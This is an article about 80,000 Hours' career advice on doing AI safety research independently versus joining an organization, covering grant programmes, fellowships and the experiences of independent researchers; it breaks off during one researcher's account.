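# 80,000 Hours' career advice on independent AI safety research versus joining an organization

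## The options open to an AI safety researcher, and what 80,000 Hours does

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It is named for the number of hours, roughly, in a working life. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to help others as much as possible with limited time and money, and it now concentrates on risks from artificial intelligence. Many of the people it advises want to do AI safety research, and they have to decide whether to look for a job at an organization or work independently on a grant or savings.

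Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work that aims to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. It can be empirical, with experiments on existing models, or theoretical, with mathematical and conceptual work. AI governance research is about which laws, policies and institutions should guide AI. 80,000 Hours also recommends what it calls macrostrategy research, which covers the largest questions about humanity's future, such as which threats matter most.

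### What 80,000 Hours publishes

80,000 Hours is best known for its career guide, podcast, job board and free one-to-one advice. It also publishes problem profiles, which argue for working on a particular problem, and career reviews, which each assess the benefits and drawbacks of one career path, who suits it and how to enter it. Two terms recur in the reviews. Career capital means the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that improve a person's later options. Personal fit means how well someone is likely to do in a job compared with others who might do it.

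In September 2026, the menu of 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* listed nine AI-focused career reviews, on paths including hardware, advocacy and grantmaking. None of the nine is about independent research, so readers have to look for advice on it in reviews of other paths.

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but until recently it spread its effort more widely. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that the staff changed course because they thought AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could plausibly arrive within a decade, and they lacked the capacity to cover AI safety well alongside everything else. They kept the old articles online and went on listing some non-AI jobs, but more or less stopped writing about other subjects. The article originally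 referred to AGI by 2030. The staff changed that wording in early 2026 because they now think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though they give neither period a probability above one half. These estimates matter for any career plan that begins with five years of training.

80,000 Hours also changed its legal form in 2025. Until 1 April of that year, it was a project of Effective Ventures, a group of charities that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and others (*Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation*). 80,000 Hours (2025) describes two new British entities: a nonprofit company that runs the website, podcast, job board and advising, and a registered charity that receives donations and owns the intellectual property. When a reader asked why there were two, 80,000 Hours answered that the British charity regulator does not consider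 some of its work clearly charitable, such as advising someone who is considering a job at a for-profit company. This would include advice about jobs at AI companies.

### Who pays, who decides and for how long

In its main review of the field, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the organization says that researchers generally work at major AI companies, in academia or in "independent nonprofits". That last phrase invites confusion. An independent nonprofit is an employer. It stands apart from the AI companies and the universities, but its staff have managers, salaries and colleagues. An independent researcher is someone whom no institution employs to do the research. (80,000 Hours used the word in yet another sense in 2025, when it called itself an independent organisation after leaving its parent.)

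AI companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers and pay them out of revenue and investors' money. A research lead proposes projects, sets direction and manages a team, while a research contributor carries out the research, though 80,000 Hours notes that the boundary between the two roles has blurred at some large labs. The company decides which teams exist. Researchers get feedback from colleagues, who often work on the same models.

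Nonprofits and think tanks also pay salaries, but the money comes from donors. Their employees therefore depend on grants too, although someone else writes the applications. Examples include Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are unsafe, and METR, which assesses whether leading models could pose catastrophic risks. Senior staff choose the agenda, within the limits of what they can raise money for, and raising it takes time. At Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes around 20 hours of the applicant's time. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a university notice about one Coefficient programme for building up the field, puts the average grant at around $300,000, often over several years.

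Universities offer the longest stretch of funding that a newcomer is likely to get, since a PhD takes four to six years. The supervisor's interests narrow the choice of topic, and how much a student learns depends heavily on the supervisor's quality, which is hard to judge in advance. 80,000 Hours warns that doctoral students work for long periods with very little supervision or feedback, which makes a PhD more like independent research than it may sound. Professors set their own direction but also teach, mentor students and compete with many others for outside money. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million fund for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) with partners including OpenAI and Microsoft. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The fund shortlisted 101 applications and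 announced 60 grantees.

Independent researchers live on a personal grant or on savings. They choose their own research question, although those who want a grant have to persuade a funder first, and nobody is obliged to read their drafts. Grant funding is short-term. Some of the sample applicants in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* want to take a degree, which can last for years, but the others who specify a length ask for between three months and a year. When the funding ends, the researcher finds a job, applies again or stops.

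### Fellowships and shared offices

Several arrangements fall between taking a job and working alone. One is a fellowship, a fixed-term, usually paid programme that gives a newcomer a mentor and a project. The fellowship mentioned most often is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), whose mentors focus mainly on empirical research. A fellow has no lasting employer but does have an experienced mentor, whose role is to say when the project is going wrong and whose interests shape what the fellow works on.

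ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is closer to a course. It teaches machine-learning engineering from a curriculum by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work. 80,000 Hours calls the curriculum "probably very challenging without mentorship", which is a fair reason to take it with others. Athena, another programme, offers mentorship to women with technical backgrounds who want jobs in the field.

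LISA in London and FAR Labs in Berkeley, California, are shared offices that can host independent researchers, giving them a desk and neighbours who work on similar questions and may well read a draft. A place in either office doesn't come with a salary, so researchers there still need a grant.

### How an individual gets a grant in 2026

For most of the past decade, the obvious place to apply for a grant was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which part-time managers ran within EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to EA Funds, the LTFF had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The average grant was a little over $40,000, and many went to individuals.

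The managers closed the LTFF in August 2026. Caleb Parikh (2026), in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, gives several reasons. Other grantmakers now run large programmes of small grants, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants that Parikh was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were also legally complex, and many of these took up disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre. A charity that funds another charity can rely on the recipient's legal status, but when it funds an individual, it has to satisfy itself that the work is charitable.

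Individuals can still apply for funding in several places. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which replaced the LTFF, has a full-time team. BlueDot, a British organization that teaches courses on AI safety, offers individuals small Rapid Grants and larger *Career Transition Grants*. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka (2026) announced the newest option, a platform where many donors jointly fund applications.

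| Programme | Typical sum | Wait for a decision | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, career development and transition funding | No set range; the applicant proposes a budget | Aims for six weeks | Degrees, independent study, unpaid internships, career exploration |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Small projects and learning, including living costs |
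| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | A full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | No published figure yet | New projects by individuals or organizations |
| Lightcone Commons | No set range | About 2 months from a round's deadline | Whatever a participating donor chooses to back |

The typical grant is smaller than the upper ends of these ranges suggest. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million across 1,362 Rapid Grants, or about $3,200 each, enough for computing time or a few weeks' rent. Its 84 Career Transition Grants average about $63,000, and their recipients are supervised more closely than the phrase "independent research" might suggest. They work full-time, send weekly updates and check in regularly with a member of staff. The grant does not make them employees, and a recipient who finds a full-time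 job returns the unspent money. BlueDot generally does not pay for a master's degree or a PhD, whereas Coefficient Giving lists graduate study first among the things it supports.

Funding options also depend on where the applicant lives. Coefficient accepts applications from any country, but BlueDot cannot send money to China, India or about twenty other places. Habryka reports that paying people in India or Russia has been nearly impossible.

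The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications at any time, but it started with only about $1 million. Unless it raises more, it can make roughly two dozen grants of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) average size. Its staff have declined to promise a response time until they can keep to one. EA Funds acknowledges that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead. In early 2025, by contrast, the LTFF promised answers about six weeks after its deadline and most of the money a month after that.

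Lightcone Commons is much larger. Habryka expected donors to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with recommendations due by 23 October 2026, and hoped for similar rounds every three months. Evaluators rank the applications, and donors decide how much money to entrust to each evaluator. If an individual's work counts as charitable, the platform arranges fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes legal responsibility for the money. Successful applicants should receive the money within a month of the recommendations. One reader complained that a wait of two to five months was slow. Habryka replied that the average would end up closer to two months, that some donors' agents could make small grants much faster, and that monthly rounds might follow in 2027.

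Much of this money is meant to help people enter the field. Coefficient asks applicants how the grant will help them enter a career in which they can reduce catastrophic risks, and the four past recipients it chose to profile all went on to jobs at organizations or to a PhD. BlueDot does allow for "a sustained independent contribution" as an outcome. The Transformative AI Fund will fund individuals, but its staff argue that the field is short of organizations. A good applicant could plausibly get six months of funding from these sources, but six years would take a long series of successful applications.

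### Coefficient Giving's several roles

Coefficient Giving funds 80,000 Hours, many of the organizations that 80,000 Hours recommends (including Redwood Research), and some individuals. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts total donations up to January 2026 at about £45 million, of which Coefficient gave more than £20 million. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. When 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures, one of the five directors of its new company was a Coefficient staff member who had earlier managed 80,000 Hours' advising. Coefficient's page on grants for individuals points applicants to 80,000 Hours' list of careers, and 80,000 Hours' job board advertises Coefficient's vacancies with a disclaimer about the funding.

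None of this shows that Coefficient dictates the advice. 80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list in 2016, and its donor page shows no Coefficient donation before 2017. Coefficient also funds both jobs and grants, so its donations give 80,000 Hours no obvious reason to favor one over the other. In 2025, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million for technical research, for anything from computing credits to starting new organizations.

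It seems reasonable to have the milder worry that the advice could tilt towards jobs at organizations without anyone at Coefficient asking for it. A funder that has put a lot of money into research organizations wants them to hire well. 80,000 Hours helps them do so through its headhunting service and its job board, which has nothing to list for someone who wants to work independently.

The choice of experts may matter as much as the money. Three people reviewed 80,000 Hours' main article on technical research: Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR AI, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. All three work at organizations that the article recommends, so they know what those employers look for, but they are probably less able to describe what independent research is like when a six-month grant is about to end.

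## What 80,000 Hours advises and how its advice has changed

For ten years, 80,000 Hours has mostly advised people not to start with independent research, though it does not tell them to avoid it altogether. Its main reason, which has barely changed, is that people learn to do research by getting feedback, and those who work alone tend to get little of it. Its advice on where to get feedback has changed more.

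### From a supervisor's topic to an engineering job

In August 2016, Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher, wrote *AI safety syllabus*, a reading list with career notes, for 80,000 Hours (Leike, 2016). He advised undergraduates to choose a thesis supervisor who had time for them over a famous one. He also told them to work on something the supervisor found interesting, because they would get more feedback. He called it "risky" to pursue their own ideas at this point, since they usually wouldn't get much supervision. He then recommended a PhD, which employers usually required of researchers, and suggested turning to AI safety only in its last year or two. He advised students to submit papers to the best conferences, because a rejection there would probably come with more useful comments than they would get elsewhere.

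In March 2018, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Leike, who was by then at DeepMind, for the podcast episode *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Wiblin asked how far people should follow the traditional paths, and how far they should try safety research on their own or with like-minded people outside an institution. Leike replied that people who try early on to be independent researchers "tend not to be very successful with that". He recommended the established paths because they teach research skills, which he said mattered more to him than the PhD itself.

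Leike gave no examples or figures, so his claim is one researcher's impression. He was also recruiting for DeepMind's safety team, which wanted more people with machine learning PhDs and could not find enough who were excited about safety. His claim covers only people who go independent early on. He did not discuss people who leave a research job after, say, five years to work alone.

In November 2018 the podcast had two guests who had left PhDs to become engineers. In Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), Daniel Ziegler describes going on leave from Stanford after two weeks, partly because he had no vision of his own for useful safety research. He studied for about six weeks and got a job on OpenAI's safety team, where he could help with an existing research agenda. Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, had left a neuroscience PhD after three years because she found the work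 solitary and the feedback slow. She advises people to find out how they work without set steps by trying something with lower stakes than a PhD, such as a side project. Both were talking about doctoral study, but their complaints apply at least as much to independent research, where there is no supervisor.

Olsson also wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide for listeners who wanted to follow them. Readers who had to quit their jobs to study, and lacked the savings, could apply for training money from Effective Altruism Grants, a programme that funded career changes. Olsson expected learning to implement and debug machine learning algorithms to take at least 200 hours, told readers that they did not need to do novel research, and suggested that they email their study plan to the team they hoped to join.

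Ziegler had done much the same. He succeeded through self-study, but he had help. Dario Amodei, a prospective employer who led OpenAI's safety team, advised him on what to study, and a housemate worked through 20 to 30 papers with him. 80,000 Hours added a note in 2022 that the field seemed to need software engineers even more than before, and that they could enter it knowing less about AI safety than the guide implied.

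### The technical review since 2023

80,000 Hours continued to treat a machine learning PhD as the usual first step for researchers into the early 2020s. In 2023, it relaxed this advice in a new review of technical safety research, which drew heavily on a step-by-step career guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith. It still considered a PhD close to the default for people who want to be research leads, but pointed out that most jobs don't need one and that research contributors can often prepare better by working as engineers.

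The advice on independent research did not loosen in the same way. In 2023, 80,000 Hours described the path as working "at major AI labs, in academia, or in independent nonprofits". It updated the review in 2024 and has edited it since, but the only change to that list in the August 2026 version is "companies" in place of "labs".

The review's only advice on working alone, apart from a line about shared offices, is about learning. 80,000 Hours says many of the people it talks to try to learn independently. It thinks this can be a great idea for some but is "fairly tough for many", because they have much less structure and mentorship.

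The remark comes in the advice on theoretical research, where it matters most. There are fewer theoretical jobs than empirical ones, and most of the contributor roles are probably in universities, so someone strong in mathematics could easily fail to find an employer. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a person might spend 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and another 10 to 100 hours trying to come up with new ideas about it. It also suggests leading empirical research first and moving to theory later. The review doesn't propose a grant for independent theoretical research, but it refers readers to Rogers-Smith's guide for ways to fund a move into the field.

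The case for a job is stronger for empirical research. 80,000 Hours thinks the best way to learn is to work somewhere that combines high-quality engineering with cutting-edge research, and names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three companies. Jobs also pay far more than grants. The review cites median pay of $222,000 for a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, more than five times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant, and suggests safety researchers may earn even more, including at nonprofits.

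These jobs are hard to get, which 80,000 Hours attributes to a shortage of managers. This makes its advice harder to follow than it sounds, because organizations have too few people to supervise newcomers, and the lack of such people is also what makes working alone so difficult. Better preparation may help an applicant get one of the few places, but it doesn't increase the number of managers.

### Macrostrategy and governance in the 2026 reviews

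80,000 Hours comes closest to a general verdict on independent research in *Macrostrategy research*, one of its 2026 reviews. It guesses that working independently is not usually the most effective way to do macrostrategy research, because the work won't get the kind of feedback it might get inside a think tank or other dedicated organization. The work would also have fewer "pathways to impact", meaning ways of reaching people who might act on it. 80,000 Hours offers no comparison of researchers to support this guess.

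80,000 Hours thinks macrostrategy researchers do better among people who work on the same questions and have an audience for the answers. Its objection here isn't to the lack of an employer in itself, because the same guess covers academics, who have salaries, colleagues and often decades of security.

Such places are scarce. 80,000 Hours estimates that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research related to AI, in a handful of very small and selective teams, so most capable applicants presumably won't get in. It wishes it had more openings to advertise. Its job board also lists funding opportunities for this kind of work, which makes it somewhat more useful to independent researchers. People with experience and a project in mind could found an organization. For everyone else, 80,000 Hours recommends starting a blog, spending 10 or 20 hours on a small question, asking researchers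 for comments and then trying a fellowship. One of the mentoring streams at MATS is with Forethought, which 80,000 Hours considers the clearest example of an organization in this field.

The review also recommends following four "independent researchers": Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler, Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith. The label is doubtful for Carlsmith at least, since he announced a move to Anthropic in November 2025 and the review discusses work from that December. The technical review still describes Ngo as a researcher at OpenAI. More importantly, at least three of the four spent years in institutions first. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Ngo worked at OpenAI and Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy. They already had readers and contacts who would comment on a draft, so a newcomer can't learn much from them about starting alone.

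80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* is more encouraging about a first attempt at independent governance research. It counts independent projects as research experience, which it considers the most important qualification for the work, and advises beginners to write an analysis, post it on a blog and ask people whose judgment they respect for comments. But it advises people who get no positive feedback after a month or so, and don't feel they are making much progress, against spending much more time researching on their own. It says they might do better in a fellowship or graduate programme, because many researchers need mentors and colleagues, especially early in their careers.

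A month is very short for policy research. In the same review, 80,000 Hours reports that several experts warn that a lot of AI governance research may turn out to be useless. Results take a long time to appear, and even then it is often hard to tell whether a piece of research affected a policy. A beginner can't wait for that evidence and has to rely on the opinions of good readers. The one-month limit makes most sense as a test of whether someone should keep working without help. 80,000 Hours doesn't use it to judge whether the person can do research at all, which it would test poorly. It adds that most research is fairly independent even in a job, so people who can only be productive when working very closely with a team should probably look for another career.

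80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* covers work such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and checking whether a regulation is enforceable. It says this work can be done at auditors, think tanks, other nonprofits, AI companies and governments, but doesn't discuss doing it alone on a grant. The job market may explain the omission. 80,000 Hours reports far more open roles than qualified people to fill them, the opposite of the situation in macrostrategy, so a qualified person has less reason to apply for a grant. Some of the work also requires access that an individual is unlikely to get, such as a security clearance. Still, someone without an employer or a long CV can become a credible voice by writing one widely read analysis of a technical policy question.

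### The case for trying it, and how long to try

80,000 Hours' advice is most favorable to independent research in *Research skills*, a general article on learning to do research. It describes independent work as one of the normal ways to do "practical but big picture research", meaning work on important questions that no single academic discipline can settle. Examples include how hard the AI alignment problem will be to solve and which global problems are most pressing. The article says people can establish themselves in this work through self-study, either in their free time or on a grant. It mentions two funders, Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, but the latter closed in August 2026.

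80,000 Hours gives four milestones for judging progress:

- Researchers regularly spend time on building their skills and on telling others what they find.
- They think they have made several points that are new, correct and of some importance.
- Several people whose judgment they respect, and who have thought seriously about the subject, agree and have learned something from the work.
- They are making contacts who seem likely to lead to funding or a job.

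The article warns that many people find the first of these the hardest, because it is hard to stay motivated when nobody else is directing the work. Its further reading includes a podcast episode with Robert Long on making independent research more fun. The last two milestones depend on other people, so someone who writes for a year without showing anyone the work cannot reach them, however good the work is.

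80,000 Hours roughly estimates that someone very well suited to independent research can often reach the milestones in a year of full-time work, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time estimate involves much less work. A full-time year has about 260 working days, while one day a week comes to 104 days over two years and 156 over three, or 40% to 60% as many.

80,000 Hours gives no source for the guideline and doesn't explain the gap. Some gap would make sense, because ideas can develop between working days and a busy reader may take weeks to comment on a draft whether or not its author works full-time. But the numbers are too rough to plan a budget around the difference. People with jobs can test themselves without quitting, and may use fewer working days by doing so.

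The full-time figure fits badly with short-term grants. A six-month grant would last about half the time 80,000 Hours expects even an excellent researcher to need to reach the milestones, and the next application would be due before the grant ran out. The one-month limit in the policy review is compatible with this timetable because it concerns the first encouraging comments from readers, which should come long before the researcher has a reputation.

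General advice might also be wrong for some people because researchers' output varies so much. 80,000 Hours argues that the differences are enormous, citing the physicist William Shockley, who studied publications and patents at laboratories and universities. Shockley suggested that a researcher's output is the product of several abilities, such as finding a good question, recognizing a worthwhile result and writing adequately. If there are eight such abilities, someone who is 50% above average in all of them would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much as the average researcher. An exceptional person working alone might therefore do better than a typical one with every advantage.

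The same arithmetic also supports the advice to find colleagues. One of Shockley's factors is responding well to feedback, which a researcher can't do without receiving any. If working alone halves that factor and leaves the other seven unchanged, it halves total output too, for exceptional and ordinary researchers alike. The model can't show how large the loss really is, but it shows why talent alone wouldn't make up for it.

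### Warnings about AI companies, and advice by omission

80,000 Hours calls the risk of doing harm the most important drawback of technical safety work, and warns specifically that working at a leading AI company carries this risk. One worry is that an employee will help make AI more capable, even if they joined to make it safer. The policy review gives a similar warning about governance jobs at these companies, though such jobs may offer real influence over how the companies handle risk.

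These warnings are a bigger change than anything in the advice on independent research. In 2018 Leike told Wiblin and Harris's listeners that people worried too much about working on AI capabilities and should concentrate on their career capital. He was speaking as a guest, and 80,000 Hours did not necessarily share his view. But by 2023 the organization had published a separate career review on whether to work at a frontier AI company, and its reviews of other paths now refer readers to it before they apply.

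The warnings aren't an argument for working alone. Someone who rules out AI companies can still apply to nonprofits, universities and governments, all of which 80,000 Hours recommends. Working alone doesn't remove the risk of doing harm either, because researchers disagree about which technical approaches would help and sometimes think a rival approach would make matters worse. An independent researcher could spend a year on one of those approaches without hearing from anyone who thinks it is dangerous.

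Richard Ngo argued in 2019 that a community recommends careers implicitly as well as explicitly. This seems relevant to 80,000 Hours, whose readers notice which careers it writes about. In August 2026, its site had more than 70 career reviews, including reviews of nursing, actuarial science and the pursuit of fame in art and entertainment, but none of independent research. 80,000 Hours could reasonably reply that independent research is a way of working and not a separate occupation, but the same is largely true of academic research, which does have a review.

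80,000 Hours' success stories also mostly feature people who joined organizations, and few, if any, feature someone who started and stayed independent. Its example of a big-picture researcher is Ajeya Cotra, who did that work as an employee of Coefficient Giving. The article also describes how 80,000 Hours staff introduced Neel Nanda to safety researchers and helped him get internships, after which he joined DeepMind. Nanda has since appeared on the podcast to discuss leading a team there and to advise people who want to work at an AI company. The article also mentions Chris Olah, who became an AI researcher without an undergraduate degree and went on to work at AI companies.

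## What independent researchers report from experience

Independent researchers have also written about their experiences, mostly on the Effective Altruism Forum or on LessWrong, a discussion site where a lot of AI safety research first appears.

### Researchers who have made it last

John Wentworth makes the most enthusiastic case for independence. In 2021, at 29, he expected to make about $90,000 working on whatever problems he thought mattered most. That was about 40% of the median pay 80,000 Hours gives for a Bay Area software engineer, but he had no manager and almost none of the pretence he disliked in universities. A grant application took him about a day to write, and he usually had a decision in about a month.

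Wentworth studies the theory of agency, roughly what it means for something to have goals and act on them. He thinks the subject suits independent researchers because nobody yet knows how to frame its main problems. Researchers who aren't committed to an organization's agenda can bring in tools that others lack, and Wentworth took his from fields such as systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. But they have to write a lot to explain their assumptions, which other researchers don't share. Wentworth can finish an application in a day because he has already done most of the explaining in public.

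Wentworth thinks most people need roughly graduate-level technical knowledge to prepare for independent research, though not a PhD. He never went to graduate school himself. He also thinks they should be able to answer two questions from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that the Long-Term Future Fund funded a large majority of applicants with clear answers, at a time when it was complaining of too few good projects to support.

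He needed about a year to get started himself. He quit a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried a few other things and got his first grant in late 2019. He thought someone with the same background and a clearer aim might need only a few months.

Wentworth's enthusiasm worried some readers. One warned that people who long for the imagined life of an independent researcher might pursue it without enough savings, or give up too good a career for it. The reader advised them to secure their finances first and set a date for looking for another job. A 50-year-old independent researcher added that good new ideas may attract little interest on LessWrong. Wentworth says that experienced researchers ignore most posts there, and recommends writing to them directly.

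Steven Byrnes took a safer route, starting AI safety as a hobby in 2019 alongside a full-time job and children. At first he hoped only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas were bad. He blogged about some better ones for about a year before applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, which rejected him but told him what was missing. Someone forwarded the application, and a few months later he had an offer from another funder.

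Byrnes still works on his own agenda, which is how to align an AI that learns the way a human brain does. The Astera Institute has supported him since August 2022. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he compares the year's work to wading through waist-deep mud, and says he tried to stay in good spirits by keeping a list of things he had learned. He has plenty of contact with other researchers. A coworker, Seth Herd, found a mistake in one draft that led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite all of it.

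Abram Demski became independent because he lost his job at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that closed his team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he says that dealing with MIRI's decision, and then applying for grants and jobs, took up much of his research time. He later received grants and donations for 2025 and 2026.

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) lists what he did with the first year's money. He supervised four people, published two conference papers (one of them drafted in 2024) and wrote a blog post every day in November. He had also planned to publish recorded meetings as an introduction to his research, but he dislikes listening to himself and had uploaded only two by January 2026. By then he was also asking for money for 2027.

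### Why beginners have a harder time

When Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022), he had been doing independent research alongside a PhD for about a year and was about to spend six months on AI safety full-time. He had enjoyed independent research, but 80,000 Hours and others had put him in touch with people who were considering it, and he worried that bad experiences would discourage some of them.

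He finds it paradoxical that people often present independent research as one of three standard options for newcomers, alongside academia and a job in industry, even though it requires skills that people usually learn under a mentor. Independent researchers have to set an agenda, discipline themselves and notice when their own work is going wrong. An organization would probably like to hire anyone who can already do these things well, and anyone who can't is unlikely to produce good research alone.

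Hobbhahn still thinks independent research can make sense for people whose agenda no organization has taken up, and gives Wentworth as an example. It can also suit PhD students with a side project, people between jobs, and people who don't want full-time work or who want to stay in a particular place. Byrnes replied that he had gone independent because he didn't want to move and few organizations would hire him remotely. Hobbhahn also includes good applicants who miss out because there aren't enough jobs, though he worries that independent research will become the answer for everyone organizations don't have room for.

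Hobbhahn's account of a typical project is discouraging. A newcomer has a plausible idea and gets a grant. The work starts well but runs into obstacles, and the researcher narrows the question twice. When the money is about to run out, they publish an unfinished piece, receive some polite encouragement, and move on dissatisfied. No one involved is lazy or stupid, and the funder's decision was reasonable. Hobbhahn thinks these projects could go better if researchers took steps that an employer or supervisor would otherwise take for them.

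He recommends writing two or three pages on the project's purpose and first steps, then asking a more senior person whether the project is worthwhile and small enough for one researcher. He also suggests looking for collaborators, committing from the start to publish something (even if nothing works), and regularly asking whether more work would change the decision to continue. He thinks joining a programme such as MATS is almost certainly better than working alone, if its research areas overlap with the researcher's interests.

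Hobbhahn also tells people to decide whether they want to produce new research or learn how to do it. Many of the people he advises realize they would rather learn, and he thinks replicating existing work is a perfectly good way to do so. One reader, Jozdien, had tried to produce something entirely original from the start. Jozdien learned from the attempt, but didn't know the field well enough to tell what was new. Jozdien got discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

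In 2023 Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and became its chief executive. He therefore worked independently for only a short time, which fits his view that most people should treat independent research as temporary.

Researchers can have a mentor without an employer. A former head of MIRI's communications team began full-time technical research in January 2026, with no job and a grant application pending. Wentworth explains his work to this researcher, who finds that a few hours with him provide about a week of material to study.

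### Running out of money

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher before giving up in March 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he writes that he had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from other researchers. He supported himself with part-time work for much of the four years. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he also had to pay social insurance and save for gaps between grants.

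He wrote software, drew up 23 possible research projects and ran experiments on one of them. But his results weren't good enough to persuade Christiano to continue funding him, and two other funders then rejected him. He had been admitted to AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, but couldn't find the money to support himself while it ran. For family reasons, he didn't want to relocate, and he knew of no alignment organization that would hire him remotely.

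Möhn thought that money was the main requirement because it would buy time to study, get results and meet people, but he needed better results to get the money. When a reader asked what would have helped, he first named a patient mentor who could talk to him every week from 2016. He later added that the mentor should have noticed that he lacked the basics of machine learning and told him to spend a year or two studying. He also agreed with a reader who suggested working as a machine learning engineer anywhere for a while and then moving to safety, though he took a software job instead.

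In 2023 another researcher tried independent research for two months on a Long-Term Future Fund grant, spending a week or two on an open problem in each of several subfields. They loved the freedom and found it easier than expected to start contributing, but struggled to choose what to do next and to know when to stop. The first month, when they worked at home, went worse than the second, when they had a desk in a shared office. They wanted to continue, but their next grant application failed. The fallback was to deliver pizzas while waiting for other funders to reply.

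Some drawbacks of independent research don't depend on how good the research is. A researcher in France gets grants through a nonprofit because self-employed people there have trouble renting a flat or getting a loan. A reader who had a steady private-sector job and hoped to start a family found the idea of living on six-month grants frightening.

A small grant can also keep someone going for too long. The founder of a start-up for automating safety research, who left a machine learning job in late 2024, raised $125,000. After computing costs, that wouldn't pay two Bay Area salaries for more than six months. In 2026 the founder, burned out, stopped and suggested that grants too small for the work may do more harm than good. The company had to build software, so its costs were much higher than a theorist's. Still, the founder wondered whether independent funding and a loose affiliation would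 have been better than starting an organization.

### Having nobody to answer to

Researchers with enough money may still not get the work done. Around 2022, a programmer in Oxford received about £40,000 for six months of alignment research, which matched the programmer's earlier salary at a start-up. The programmer lived cheaply on a canal boat, had free use of an office two days a week and could explain the planned work to anyone who asked, but for months could not write it down. The only bad consequence of producing no research before Christmas was that future funders might refuse. The programmer doubted that the work was valuable and organized a retreat instead.

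Another researcher got stuck after a full-time contract at MIRI ended in September 2023. *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* describes an attempt to work out, mostly by reading and thinking alone, whether MIRI was right that other approaches to AI safety had little chance of succeeding. The researcher set a deadline of the end of September, but let it pass and spent two more months on the question. By then the researcher was too embarrassed by the lack of progress to want to talk to anyone about it.

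Giving up on settling the question helped the researcher. In January 2024 the researcher joined ARENA, the engineering course, just to learn a skill. Some half-formed ideas grew into a research project as the researcher explained them to people at the LISA office in London, and an employee of Apollo Research spent a weekend helping to build a first version. The researcher then led two rounds of the project with volunteers from SPAR, a programme that matches mentors with part-time researchers, and got a job in AI security at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Some of the ideas came from the solitary months, but the ideas became usable only when other people heard them.

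A software developer who moved into AI safety in 2022 made a different mistake, which was spending too long on one project. After joining AI Safety Camp in 2023, the developer worked on it for 453 hours over 10 to 12 months, or around ten hours a week. It produced a workshop paper, but the developer thinks the team should have published what it had when the camp ended. By contrast, an entry for a UK AISI bounty took a few hours to propose and about three weeks to build, and it won. The developer now recommends projects of one or two months that a senior researcher has approved.

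### Mentors and employers are not a complete answer

Jay Bailey got little done even though he had a mentor. He was a software engineer with three and a half years' experience and no background in machine learning when the Long-Term Future Fund paid for him to retrain, as he explains in *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant* (2022). He then went on to MATS, which he describes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024). He had applied to any mentor who might accept him, wasn't very excited by the work he was given, and spent time improving his mathematics although his strength was engineering.

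He then moved into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He accepted six months of funding for a project before discovering that he wasn't suited to this kind of research. At first he blamed himself for working too few hours, and hesitated to ask his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, for information he needed.

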